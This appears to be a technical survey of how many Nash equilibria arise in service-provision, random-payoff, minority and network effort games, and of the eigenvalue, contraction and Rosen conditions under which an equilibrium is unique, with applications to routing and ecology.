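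There are around 10²⁹⁷ good equilibria, but they make up fewer than one in 10⁸³⁰ of the total. About 10²⁹⁵ of them are optimal. Having so many optimal equilibria makes it hard to predict who will use which unit, but every user gets the same payoff in all of them, because they differ only in how users choose between units that they value equally.

### The worst and best equilibria at each correlation

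The table shows the lowest and highest total utilities that Altarelli and colleagues found in one game for each value of c. Their search algorithm, which is related to the cavity method, produces actual allocations. The ratio in the last column is their estimate of the price of anarchy. The true figure is at least that high, and could be higher because the search may have missed more extreme equilibria.

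| c | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 800 | 9,868 | 12.34 |
| −0.5 | 857 | 9,840 | 11.48 |
| 0 | 1,057 | 9,858 | 9.33 |
| 0.5 | 1,782 | 9,853 | 5.53 |
| 1 | 6,139 | 7,965 | 1.30 |

The gap in utilities is narrower at c = −0.5, where they range from about 7,621 to 9,687, and it disappears when c is 0 or higher.

The bad equilibria of the service-provision game are more robust than the worst equilibria of ordinary congestion games. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives reasons to dismiss the latter as artificial. When an equilibrium in an ordinary congestion game is as bad as the theoretical limit allows, every player is indifferent between their current action and the one they would take in an optimal allocation. Such games need fine-tuned payoffs, and players can easily avoid the bad outcome by randomising.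 In the bad equilibria of the service-provision game, many users would gain by moving to a better unit, but they can't get in.

### Which equilibria users reach

Altarelli and colleagues simulated three procedures that always end in an equilibrium:

- Greedy assignment: users arrive in random order, and each takes the best unit with room.
- Best response from random starts: each user begins at a random unit with room. They then take turns moving to better units until nobody can improve.
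- Best response from bad starts: this works in the same way, except that each user begins at the worst unit with room.

For c between −0.5 and 0.25, all three came close to the highest conceivable total utility, which averaged 9,843 across the games. The average over all equilibria was 4,817 at c = −0.5 and 5,775 at c = 0.25, which are 51% and 41% below that figure. Selfish users therefore reached extremely rare equilibria.

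The number of equilibria of a given type does not determine how many starting points lead to them. At a random start, the average load is about 10.5 per user, which leaves roughly 1,500 of the 12,000 capacity free, so some users can immediately move to a better unit. When c is −1, a user places a smaller load on a unit it prefers, so each move frees more capacity than it uses and allows further moves. Users keep moving until almost everyone has a favourite unit. A bad equilibrium requires practically every unit to be full, which neither the random start nor the later moves produce.

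When c is −1, bad starts usually leave users stuck at a low total utility, because users take up the most room on the units they like least. In 93.2% of a million runs, they got stuck at a total utility between 1,135 and 1,734. In the others, they reached an optimal or nearly optimal equilibrium. At c = −0.5, only 2.0% of the runs got stuck, because the units users dislike no longer always have high loads and the starting allocation leaves more room.

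At c = −1, all three procedures led to atypical equilibria. Users ended up either near 9,868 or below 1,734, whereas the average across all equilibria is 4,182. An analyst who assumed that all equilibria were equally likely would have mispredicted all of these simulations.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) instead weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it under a particular learning process. In several games with a large price of anarchy, the optimum was only a small constant factor better than this weighted average. In the service-provision game at c = −1, the optimum is 2.4 times the average over all equilibria, but hardly better than what users reach from random starts. The weights would be very different if users tended to start at bad units.

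Simulations of this kind can predict total utility without predicting the exact equilibrium. A similar situation occurs in spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions between their atoms. A state is locally stable if reversing any single atomic magnet, or spin, would not lower the energy, so it corresponds to an equilibrium in a potential game. *Metastable States in Spin Glasses and Disordered Ferromagnets* shows that the number of such states grows exponentially with sample size. The share of starting points leading to any one state shrinks to zero, but almost all the states have the same energy per spin.

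### How tight capacity traps users

Altarelli and colleagues also varied the quality of the starting allocation from very bad to very good, in games with c = 0. With a capacity of 120 per unit, best response led to very high total utility from every start. With a capacity of 100, some runs ended in bad equilibria, more often when the start was worse. With a capacity of 80, every run stopped close to its starting point.

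These results make sense given how much capacity the users need. When c is 0, load and value are unrelated, so favourite units have an average load of about 10.5, and serving everyone at a favourite unit takes about 10,500. That fits within a total capacity of 12,000 but not within 10,000 or 8,000. At the two smaller totals, users can make only a few improving moves before they block each other. At a capacity of 80, an equilibrium lies close to almost any starting point, so predicting where users will end up requires knowing where they started.

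The bad equilibria still exist when capacity is larger, but best response does not end up at them. Altarelli and colleagues could construct equilibria at almost any level of total utility where the calculation predicts them, using the cavity equations to fix users' choices one at a time.

### Harsher competition and higher average utility

As c rises, users increasingly want the units where they take up the most room. Total utility falls as expected when capacity is small, but its average over all equilibria rises when capacity is larger. In games with 200 units of capacity 60, where each user can reach about eight units, the average rose 44%, from 4,306 at c = −1 to 6,190 at c = +1.

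This happens because almost all capacity is in use in the most numerous equilibria, whatever the value of c. In the games with 100 units, free capacity averaged only 302 out of 12,000 when c was 0.5 or less, and 393 when c was 1. Full units have high loads, which go with low values when c is −1 and high values when c is +1.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let n be the number of users with service and L the total load. Value is 16 minus load when c is −1 and load minus 5 when c is +1, so total utility is

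U = 16n − L for c = −1

U = L − 5n for c = +1

At c = −1, an average of 7.4 users had no service, so n is 992.6 and L is 11,698. The formula gives 4,184, close to the 4,182 above. At c = +1, n is 995.4 and L is 11,607, and the formula gives 6,630.

Harsher competition improves the average over a set of equilibria that users mostly do not reach, but it does not help the users in these simulations. At c = −1, best response from random starts brings total utility close to 9,868. At c = +1, it leaves almost nobody without service, so n is close to 1,000 and total utility cannot exceed 12,000 − 5,000 = 7,000.

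Increasing capacity can have a similarly misleading effect. At c = −1, in the games with 200 units, the average over all equilibria peaked at 4,896 when each unit had a capacity of 47. It was lower at a capacity of 60 because the extra room allows more users to be stuck at units they value little.

Total utility also doesn't show who gets served. At c = +1, its maximum is 8,000, reached when 800 users each have a value of 10 and a load of 15 and the other 200 have no service. (Altarelli and colleagues attribute this maximum to serving everyone at an average value of 8, but that would take a load of 13,000.) Greedy assignment comes closer to this maximum than best response does, and leaves about 177 users unserved. Altarelli and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each unserved user to measure welfare better. If the units are equally full, each unserved user adds 5 to total utility,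 so any penalty above 5 would favour best response.

### Users who come and go

In reality, the set of users changes constantly, so Altarelli and colleagues also studied games in which each of 1,000 users is present with a certain probability and about 500 take part at any one time. In one simulation, users arrived and departed at random, and those present adjusted by best response after each round. Most of the results resembled those for a fixed set of users, including the finding that users reached equilibria much better than the average equilibrium.

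*Stochastic Optimization of Service Provision with Selfish Users* (Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues, 2013) used the same kind of game to help providers decide in advance which units to switch off to save energy. It estimated users' average satisfaction over all equilibria and over random variation in which users were present. In tests with 12 users, where a computer could list every equilibrium, the estimates of total load and of the number of unserved users agreed well with the exact results in more than 99% of cases. In an example with 1,000 users and 50 units, switching off eight units reduced estimated average satisfaction by only 0.18%.

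The calculation gives every equilibrium the same weight. The paper calls this a simplifying hypothesis, adopted because the order in which users arrive and move is usually unknown. The later simulations cast doubt on it. If real users behave like the simulated ones, equal weighting will lead the provider to underestimate their satisfaction and may lead it to switch off the wrong units.

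## Random payoffs and how many equilibria they produce

The best-shot and service-provision games have many equilibria because of their simple, regular rules. Real payoffs are less regular. Theorists model this by drawing payoffs at random once and holding them fixed during play, which physicists call disorder. The number of pure equilibria depends mainly on how far the players' interests agree, and disorder alone does not make it large.

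### Independent payoffs and random potentials

When n players each have two actions and the payoffs are independent and random, a game has one pure equilibrium on average. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs that the number of pure equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 when n is large. About 37% of these large games therefore have no pure equilibrium, another 37% have exactly one, and fewer than one in a thousand have more than five.

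If all players instead receive the same payoff, drawn at random for each combination of actions, that payoff is a potential. A combination is an equilibrium if its payoff is higher than those of the n combinations that one player can reach by deviating. Each of these n + 1 payoffs is equally likely to be the highest, so each combination has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being an equilibrium, and the average number of equilibria is 2^n/(n + 1). With 20 players, the average is about 49,900, compared with one when payoffs are independent.

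Both games are equally random. With independent payoffs, a combination of choices is an equilibrium only if it meets n unrelated conditions, each of which holds with probability one half. With a random potential, the conditions all involve that combination's potential, so a high enough potential meets all of them.

The number of players matters more here than the number of actions. If two players have K actions each, a combination of actions is an equilibrium when its potential is higher than that of the 2(K − 1) combinations that differ in one player's action. A random potential therefore yields K²/(2K − 1) equilibria on average, or about K/2. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) also reports that the number of pure equilibria divided by K tends to 1/2.

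### Partial agreement and ties

Between these extremes, the players' payoffs in any one combination may have a correlation of ρ, while payoffs in different combinations remain independent. Rinott and Scarsini (2000), whose results Amiet and colleagues summarise, showed that for normally distributed payoffs the number of pure equilibria grows without limit if ρ is positive, and follows the Poisson distribution if ρ is zero. If ρ is negative, the number goes to zero. (The negative case concerns games with few players and many strategies, because the payoffs of a large group cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other.)

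If the players' payoffs have even a weak positive correlation ρ, the average number of equilibria eventually grows exponentially with the number of players n. Each payoff then has one part that all players share and another that is specific to the player. When the shared part is exceptionally high for a combination of actions, almost no player wants to deviate. Such combinations are rare, but the probability that a given combination is an equilibrium falls only as a power of n, roughly as n^(−(2−ρ)/ρ), while the number of combinations doubles with each new player. With 20 players and ρ = 0.5, the average number of equilibria is about 6,400.

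Ties between payoffs also produce exponentially many equilibria, but of a weaker kind. Amiet and colleagues assume independent payoffs and let α be the probability that two of them are equal. A player is then content with probability (1 + α)/2, so the average number of pure equilibria is

2^N × [(1 + α)/2]^N = (1 + α)^N.

If every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α is 0.5, and a game with 20 players has about 3,300 pure equilibria on average. The average number of strict equilibria is (1 − α)^N, or about one per million games. In a typical equilibrium, two-thirds of the players are indifferent between their actions, so any one of them could switch without changing their own payoff.

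Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, prove that almost all the equilibria of a large game with ties have the same average payoff per player, although the best and worst equilibria can differ a lot. When payoffs are 0 or 1, their formulas give an average payoff of 0.67 for a typical equilibrium, 1 for the best and about 0.23 for the worst.

### Random payoffs on a network

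Players on a network respond only to their neighbours, which changes the distribution of the number of equilibria but not its average. *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2011) studies games with independent payoffs on networks where each pair of players is linked with the same probability. If the average number of links per player is more than about 2 ln n, the number of equilibria again follows the Poisson distribution. If it is below about 0.5 ln n, a large network almost certainly has no pure equilibrium, unless it has hardly any links. With 10,000 players, these thresholds are about 18 and 4.6 links. The paper leaves open what happens between the two thresholds.

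As in the sparse networks discussed earlier, the obstacle is a pair of neighbours who can never both be satisfied. The simplest case is a pair linked only to each other and playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ. An isolated pair has matching-pennies payoffs with probability 1/8. A random network of 10,000 players with an average of two links each has about 183 isolated pairs, and the probability that none of them is playing matching pennies is less than one in ten billion. In a network of n players, isolated pairs become rare once the average number of links per player exceeds about 0.5 ln n.

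The same conflict arises without random payoffs when a network contains different types of people. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) studies conformists, who want to choose what most of their neighbours choose; rebels, who want to choose what the fewest choose; and stubborn agents, who never change. A pure equilibrium always exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel, but a single such link can be enough to rule one out. If all the other neighbours of a linked conformist and rebel are stubborn and evenly divided among the options, their influence cancels out. The conformist and rebel are then playing matching pennies, so no pure equilibrium exists. Pei and colleagues prove that large random networks of a broad class almost certainly contain such a pair if types are assigned at random.

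When every player is linked to every other, a small change in the population can greatly change the number of equilibria. Suppose there are two options, five conformists, 16 rebels and no stubborn agents. In every equilibrium, 11 players choose one option and 10 choose the other. The larger group contains all five conformists and any six of the rebels, so there are 2 × 8,008 = 16,016 equilibria. Adding one rebel leaves none, because conformists would switch if the 22 players split evenly, and rebels in the larger group would switch if they split unevenly. With five conformists and only four rebels, there are two equilibria, in which all the conformists choose one option and all the rebels choose the other.

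### The SK game

A link between a conformist and a rebel is an extreme failure of reciprocity, since each wants the opposite of what the other wants. The SK game makes it possible to vary reciprocity gradually. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and “Satisficing” Decisions*, introduced it as a simplified economy, and named it after the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass. Each of n players chooses S_i = +1 or −1 and receives

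payoff of i = S_i × Σ_j J_ij S_j,

where J_ij is the effect of player j on player i. These effects are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. In one illustration, the two actions are two rooms, and J_ij is positive if i likes j's company and negative if i dislikes it. The reciprocity η is the correlation between J_ij and J_ji. It is 1 if all feelings are mutual, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

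Suppose A, B and C each choose one of two rooms. A and B are friends, B and C are friends, and A and C are enemies. If A sits with B and B sits with C, then A also sits with C, so no arrangement suits all three pairs. Physicists call this frustration. If the three relationships are equally strong, six of the eight arrangements are equilibria, each with one pair unhappily placed. If they differ in strength, the only equilibria are the two arrangements where the unhappy pair is the one with the weakest relationship. Three mutual friends also have two equilibria, with everyone in one room or everyone in the other.

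The difference matters in large groups. A group of equally close friends has just two pure equilibria, however large it is. When mutual feelings are random, half of all triangles are frustrated, and there are many ways to leave some relationships unsatisfied while keeping each player content on balance.

Tanaka and Edwards calculated how fast the average number of such arrangements grows. Hwang, Folli and colleagues (2018), in *On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks*, extended the calculation to different degrees of reciprocity in a network of model neurons, where the condition for a stable pattern is the same as for a pure equilibrium here. The logarithm of the average number, divided by n, approaches

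s(η) = ln 2 + ln Φ(ηx) − ηx²/2, where x solves xΦ(ηx) = φ(ηx).

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. At η = 0, Φ is 1/2 and the logarithms cancel, so s is 0. A direct calculation gives the same result, because with unrelated feelings each player is content with probability 1/2 independently of the others, so there is one equilibrium on average. At η = 1, x is 0.506 and Φ(x) is 0.694, so s is 0.693 − 0.366 − 0.128 = 0.199 (0.1992 to four decimal places).

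| Reciprocity η | s(η) | Rough average number for 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 0.8 | 0.172 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 0.199 | 4 × 10⁸ |

For negative η, s is negative, and the average number of pure equilibria shrinks exponentially with n. The game still has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action by tossing a coin. At η = 1, the game is a potential game, so it also always has a pure equilibrium.

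A few unusual games could inflate these averages. This is not a serious concern at full reciprocity, because the typical number and the average grow at the same rate for the great majority of equilibria. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also counted equilibria in games with 40 players, and the counts agreed well with the formula across different degrees of reciprocity.

The equilibria also differ in average payoff. With full reciprocity, the best arrangement gives an average of about 1.53 per player, while most equilibria give about 1.01. Players who learn from experience get higher payoffs than in the typical equilibrium, but lower than in the best arrangement.

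### Mixed equilibria between two players

A game can have many mixed equilibria even when it has few pure ones. In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, Johannes Berg and Martin Weigt analyse games with random payoffs in which two players have N strategies each. The correlation κ between the two players' payoffs is −1 in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and 1 when both players always receive the same amount.

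A zero-sum game of this kind has a single equilibrium. As κ rises, the number of equilibria becomes exponential in N, with an entropy of about 0.362 per strategy at κ = 1. If each player has N = 50 strategies, there are roughly 70 million equilibria at κ = 1, of which only about 25 are pure. At κ = 0 there is one pure equilibrium on average, but the number of mixed equilibria is still exponential. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent among the strategies the other uses. Once the two sets of strategies in use are known, this condition normally determines all the probabilities. Very few of the roughly 4^N possible pairs of sets give an equilibrium, but the number that do still grows exponentially.

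For each κ, almost all these equilibria give both players the same payoff, and its value is nearly always the same from one equilibrium to the next. Someone who picked an equilibrium at random could therefore predict the payoffs with near certainty, but not the strategies. But the players may not pick at random, and other equilibria have very different payoffs. When κ is above about −0.59, exponentially many equilibria give payoffs above any fixed level, although they are a vanishing share of the total. Pure equilibria give especially high payoffs, because each player gets the highest payoff available against the other's strategy and mixing does not dilute it.

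Berg and Weigt calculated the logarithm of the average number of equilibria, which is an upper limit on the typical logarithm. A more complicated calculation of the typical logarithm differed from this limit by at most 3%, and listing every equilibrium in games with 18 strategies gave similar results.

Galla (2006), in *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*, added a penalty for relying heavily on one strategy. If x_i is the weight on strategy i, scaled so that the average weight is 1, the payoff from that strategy falls by 2u × x_i. Galla calls u the co-operation pressure. Its effect resembles crowding, because a strategy loses value as its own side uses it more. The number of equilibria changes abruptly at

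u_c = (1 + Γ)/(2√2),

where Γ is the correlation between the players' payoffs before the penalty. Above u_c there is one equilibrium, and below it there are exponentially many. The threshold is 0.71 for identical payoffs and 0.35 for independent ones. At Γ = −1 it falls to zero, and the equilibrium is unique whatever the pressure. The penalty thus has to be larger when the players' interests agree more. Conditions of a similar kind can guarantee a unique equilibrium in network games where players choose how much to do.

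### The minority game

Competition for a scarce resource can produce even more pure equilibria than a random potential, even when payoffs are not random. In the minority game, an odd number of players, 2k + 1, choose between two options, and the payoff from each option falls as more players choose it. The game grew out of the El Farol problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too crowded. Kets (2007) points out in *The minority game* that it is a congestion game of Rosenthal's type and therefore has a potential.

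The pure equilibria are the combinations in which k players choose one option and k + 1 the other. Their number is

2 × C(2k + 1, k),

where C(2k + 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k players out of 2k + 1. With 21 players there are 705,432, about a third of all combinations. With 101 players there are about 4 × 10²⁹. Their share of all combinations falls only as one over the square root of the number of players, so the entropy per player tends to ln 2, the highest value possible with two actions.

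None of these equilibria is strict, because a player who switches from the crowded side makes the other side the crowded one and neither gains nor loses. All of them split the players into groups of the same two sizes, so they differ only in which option is more crowded and who is on each side.

There are also mixed equilibria, which *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) characterises. If k players choose each option with certainty, the remaining player can randomise with any probability, so there are infinitely many equilibria of this kind. Otherwise, any group of players can randomise as long as fewer than k of the others choose each option with certainty, and all the randomisers must use the same, unique probability. With 21 players, this condition gives about 7.9 billion further equilibria. Everybody behaves alike in only one equilibrium, where each player chooses either option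 with probability 1/2.

Many studies of the minority game add public information, such as news that traders use to decide whether to buy or sell. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, by De Martino and Marsili, examines a version in which each of N players has two randomly drawn rules that each prescribe an action for every one of P possible signals. Each player chooses one rule and receives its average payoff over the signals. The number of equilibria is again exponential in N, and it approaches 2^N when there are very few signals per player. Their formula gives an entropy per player of about 0.50 with one signal for every ten players and 0.21 with as many signals as players (after restoring a factor of √π that is missing from one printed equation). They also listed all equilibria in games of up to 20 players, and the results agreed closely with their theory.

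*Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2008) extends the minority game to users who choose among several wireless access points. The users of an access point share its capacity equally, so in equilibrium the number of users at each point is proportional to its capacity. With thirty users and three identical access points, each point has ten users in equilibrium, and there are about 5.6 × 10¹² ways to assign them. These equilibria are strict, unlike those of the minority game, because a user who moved would share with ten others instead of nine. Every user gets the same speed in all of them, and an observer could predict the load on each access point without knowing who will connect to which.

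## Conditions under which a network game has only one equilibrium

When players can adjust an effort or a flow in small steps, instead of choosing from a short list of actions, a network game may have a single equilibrium. Several known conditions guarantee this. They generally require that players affect each other weakly enough, and how weakly depends on the shape of the network. (A game can also acquire a unique equilibrium when players have slightly different private information, which is a matter for the selection criteria discussed later.)

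### The effort game

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study games in which each player i chooses an effort x_i of zero or more and has the best response

x_i = max(0, 1 − δ Σ_j x_j),

where the sum covers i's neighbours. A player whose neighbours do nothing makes an effort of 1. Each unit of effort by a neighbour lowers this by δ, until it reaches zero. Local public goods fit this description, with δ measuring how well a neighbour's contribution replaces one's own, and so does competition between firms with similar products. All games with these best responses have the same equilibria, so it is enough to analyse the one with the simplest payoffs:

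payoff of i = x_i − x_i²/2 − δ x_i Σ_j x_j

This version has a potential,

P = Σ_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² − δ Σ_links x_i x_j,

where the last sum counts each link once.

For two linked players, if δ is below 1, the only equilibrium is for both to make an effort of 1/(1 + δ). If δ is above 1, this is still an equilibrium, but there are two more, in which one player makes an effort of 1 and the other does nothing. At δ = 1.5, for example, both players can choose 0.4, or one can choose 1 and leave the other with no reason to contribute.

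The potential P changes shape at δ = 1. If the players start from equal efforts and one does t more while the other does t less, the squared terms lower P by t² and the link term raises it by δt². When δ is below 1, P falls in this direction and in every other, so equal efforts are its only maximum. When δ is above 1, P rises towards both unequal arrangements, and equal efforts are a saddle point between two maxima.

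### The lowest eigenvalue

The same calculation works for any network. Let the players' efforts change by t × e_i, where the squares of the e_i add up to 1. The curvature of P in this direction is

−(1 + 2δ Σ_links e_i e_j).

The sum is most negative when linked players change their efforts in opposite directions. The lowest possible value of 2 Σ_links e_i e_j is the lowest eigenvalue, λ_min, of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. So if δ|λ_min| is below 1, P is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction). Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

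To see why, suppose there were two equilibria. Along the straight line between them, P is a parabola that opens downwards, so it must rise as one moves inward from at least one end. For small steps, the rise is the sum of the effects of each player's own change. At least one player can therefore raise P, and hence their own payoff, by taking a small step alone, which means that end is not an equilibrium. This argument fails in games like the best-shot game because players cannot take small steps.

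The lowest eigenvalue is large in absolute value when the players fall into two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. One player's extra effort then makes the other group do less, which makes the first group do more. For example, six players with three links each can form two groups of three, with each player linked to everyone in the other group. Then λ_min is −3 and the equilibrium is unique for δ below 1/3. If they instead form two triangles, with each player also linked to one counterpart in the other triangle, λ_min is −2 and the limit rises to 1/2. Two players in a triangle who respond to the third also respond to each other, which dampens the adjustment.

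The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary. On a star with four players, it guarantees uniqueness only for δ below 0.577, yet there is exactly one equilibrium for every δ below 1. If all players have the same number of neighbours, k, the condition is also necessary. In that case, everyone choosing 1/(1 + kδ) is an equilibrium for every δ. When δ|λ_min| exceeds 1, P is largest at a point where at least one player chooses 0, and that point is a second equilibrium.

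Any network with at least one link has a lowest eigenvalue of −1 or less, so the condition never holds at δ = 1, where neighbours' contributions are perfect substitutes. *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) gives a simple test for infinitely many equilibria at δ = 1. A network passes if it has two maximal independent sets that differ in only one member. The two players who differ are neighbours, and any split of one unit of effort between them gives an equilibrium. Two-thirds of networks with four players pass this test, as do 99.5% of those with ten.

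### Large random networks

In a large random network where every player has three links, λ_min is close to −2√2, or about −2.83. Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024), in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs*, prove that the typical difference from this value shrinks roughly as N^(−2/3), where N is the number of players. The effort game on such a network therefore has one equilibrium if δ is below 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, and several if δ is above it.

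*Local and collective transitions in sparsely-interacting ecological communities* (Marcus, Turner and Bunin, 2021) derives the same threshold for competing species. In its model, a species' abundance corresponds to effort and the strength of competition to δ. The paper also reports simulations of 100 random networks close to the threshold, each started from 30 different initial states. All 30 runs on a network ended at the same equilibrium if and only if the state with every species present was stable.

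Below the threshold, the model determines every player's effort, which is 0.488 for each player at δ = 0.35. Above the threshold, some players do nothing in every stable equilibrium, and the active ones form connected groups that get smaller as δ rises. At about 0.41, the largest group stops containing a fixed share of the population. Between 0.5 and 1, nearly all groups are single players or chains with an even number of members. Above 1, the stable equilibria are the maximal independent sets, and a network of 300 players has around 10³⁴ of them.

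### Stricter conditions

An older way to prove uniqueness is to show that best responses are a contraction, meaning that they bring any two sets of efforts closer together. Suppose every player has k neighbours and no player's effort differs by more than D between two sets of efforts. The best responses then differ by at most δkD. If δk is below 1, two different equilibria cannot exist, because best responses would have to bring them closer together while also leaving them unchanged. With three neighbours each, this guarantees uniqueness only for δ below 1/3. When players have different numbers of neighbours, the network's highest eigenvalue replaces k.

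The table compares the two conditions with the actual limit. The line, star and six-player network examples come from Bramoullé and colleagues.

| Network | Contraction: δ below | Lowest eigenvalue: δ below | Actually unique for δ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked players | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line of four | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Star of four | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1 |
| Two groups of three, linked across | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
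| Two triangles, linked in pairs | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large random network, three links each | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Ten players, all linked | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

The contraction condition is stricter because it ignores that responses can cancel out, but it guarantees that players who all respond at the same time will converge on the equilibrium. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee this. For example, if ten players are all linked to each other and δ is 0.5, the only equilibrium is an effort of 0.18 each. But if they all start at zero and respond simultaneously, their efforts alternate between 1 and zero forever.

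*The Importance of Network Topology in Local Contribution Games* (Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes, 2007) gives a condition based on the pairs of players who are not linked, and states that the equilibrium is unique if and only if this condition holds. For 300 players with three links each, the condition requires δ to be below 1/297, or about 0.0034. The "only if" part is wrong, because the equilibrium in such networks is typically unique for δ up to about 0.354.

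### Rosen's concavity condition

The eigenvalue argument relies on a potential, which exists only if neighbours affect each other symmetrically or if rescaling the payoffs can make them do so. A more general condition comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Let m_i(x) be player i's marginal payoff, which is the rate at which i's payoff rises with i's own effort when everyone's efforts are x. The condition is that, for some positive weights r_i and any two different sets of efforts x and y,

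Σ_i r_i (x_i − y_i) [m_i(x) − m_i(y)] < 0.

In words, when the players move from one set of efforts to another, those who do more must on balance find additional effort less worthwhile, and those who do less must find it more worthwhile. This condition rules out a second equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, player i could not gain by moving from x towards y, so (x_i − y_i) m_i(x) could not be negative. Player i also could not gain by moving from y towards x, so (x_i − y_i) m_i(y) could not be positive. Every term of the sum would then be zero or more, which contradicts the condition.

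The condition holds if the matrix of derivatives of r_i m_i, added to its transpose, is negative definite everywhere. In the effort game with equal weights, this is equivalent to δ|λ_min| being below 1. If influence runs in one direction only, λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix that averages the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i. For three players in a ring who each benefit only from the previous one, that eigenvalue is −1/2, so the equilibrium is unique for δ below 2. At δ = 1, everyone makes an effort of 1/2, whereas the earlier version of this ring, in which players could only buy a whole good or nothing, had no pure equilibrium.

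Rosen's condition never holds in a game with finitely many actions, even if players can randomise. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the sum in Rosen's condition is zero whenever x and y differ only in one player's probabilities. The penalty that Galla added to random two-player games makes these payoffs curved, which is why a large enough penalty leaves only one equilibrium.

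Other results cover different kinds of payoffs:

- Players may respond to the average effort of their neighbours instead of the total, so that the best response is 1 minus that average. The rescaled lowest eigenvalue is then above −1 on any connected network unless the players split into two groups with links only between them. In all other connected networks, the equilibrium is unique.
- Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, extends the eigenvalue condition to payoffs of no particular form, by comparing the lowest eigenvalue with the strength of interaction and the concavity of the payoffs.
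- Players may contribute to several public goods at once. Rébillé and Richefort (2015), in *Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies*, prove that the equilibrium is unique if nobody is connected to more than two goods and if, for each good, the total weight of the other contributors' effects on a player is below 1. Like the contraction condition, this ignores cancellation, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

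### Routing

Rosenthal's congestion game can have many equilibria because each driver is a whole unit. Suppose instead that there are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. In equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places cost the same, and no unused route is cheaper. Let c_r(f) be the cost of road r when its traffic is f. Rosenthal's sum then becomes an integral, and the equilibrium traffic levels f_r minimise

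Σ_r ∫₀^{f_r} c_r(z) dz.

If costs rise with traffic, this function is strictly convex in the f_r, so it has only one minimum. The traffic and the cost on every road are therefore unique.

Even when the equilibrium traffic on each road is unique, the routes drivers take may not be. Suppose two identical roads lead from A to B, and two more lead from B to C. In equilibrium, each road carries half the traffic. The drivers who took the upper road to B may all take the upper road to C, all take the lower one, or split between the two, as long as the other drivers balance the traffic.

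The situation is different when a few large players, such as freight companies, each control a lot of traffic and can split it among routes. If company i sends f_i units along a road with total traffic f, one more unit costs it

c(f) + f_i c′(f),

because the extra congestion also slows the company's other vehicles. Traffic added by company j raises this marginal cost by c′(f) + f_i c″(f), while traffic added by i raises j's marginal cost by c′(f) + f_j c″(f). The two effects are equal if costs rise in a straight line, and the game then has a strictly convex potential and one equilibrium. If costs curve upwards and the companies differ in size, the effects are generally unequal and this argument no longer applies.

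Nobody knew whether such games could have more than one equilibrium until 2009, when Bhaskar, Fleischer, Hoy and Huang found examples that do. In 2007, Richman and Shimkin identified the networks with one origin and one destination that guarantee a unique equilibrium for any set of large players and any cost functions that meet mild convexity conditions. These "nearly parallel" networks consist of parallel roads, or slight variations on them, joined end to end. Milchtaich had shown in 2005 that the same networks guarantee unique costs for small drivers, even when congestion affects some drivers differently from others.

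### Random interactions

Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how species help or harm each other's growth. A state is uninvadable if no absent species could grow after arriving in small numbers. In an uninvadable equilibrium, each species' abundance is

N_i = max(0, 1 − Σ_j α_ij N_j),

where α_ij is the harm that species j does to species i. This is the equilibrium condition of the effort game with a different strength for every link. Equilibria that absent species can invade do not correspond to Nash equilibria, because an inactive player would gain by becoming active.

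Ros, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations with random, non-reciprocal interactions*, consider a large number of species, S, that all interact with each other. The α_ij are random, with a standard deviation of σ/√S and a reciprocity of γ. There is one uninvadable equilibrium as long as σ is below

σ_c = √2/(1 + γ).

The threshold is 0.71 when γ is 1 and 1.41 when γ is 0. Above the threshold, the number of uninvadable equilibria grows exponentially with S.

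Rosen's condition is stricter because it covers all the species, while only about half of them are present when σ reaches the threshold. For these random matrices, it guarantees uniqueness only when σ is below 1/√(2(1 + γ)), which is 0.5 when γ is 1. At that γ, the lowest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is −2σ, which reaches −1 at σ = 0.5, but the lowest eigenvalue for the species present is −√2 σ, which doesn't reach −1 until σ = 0.71.

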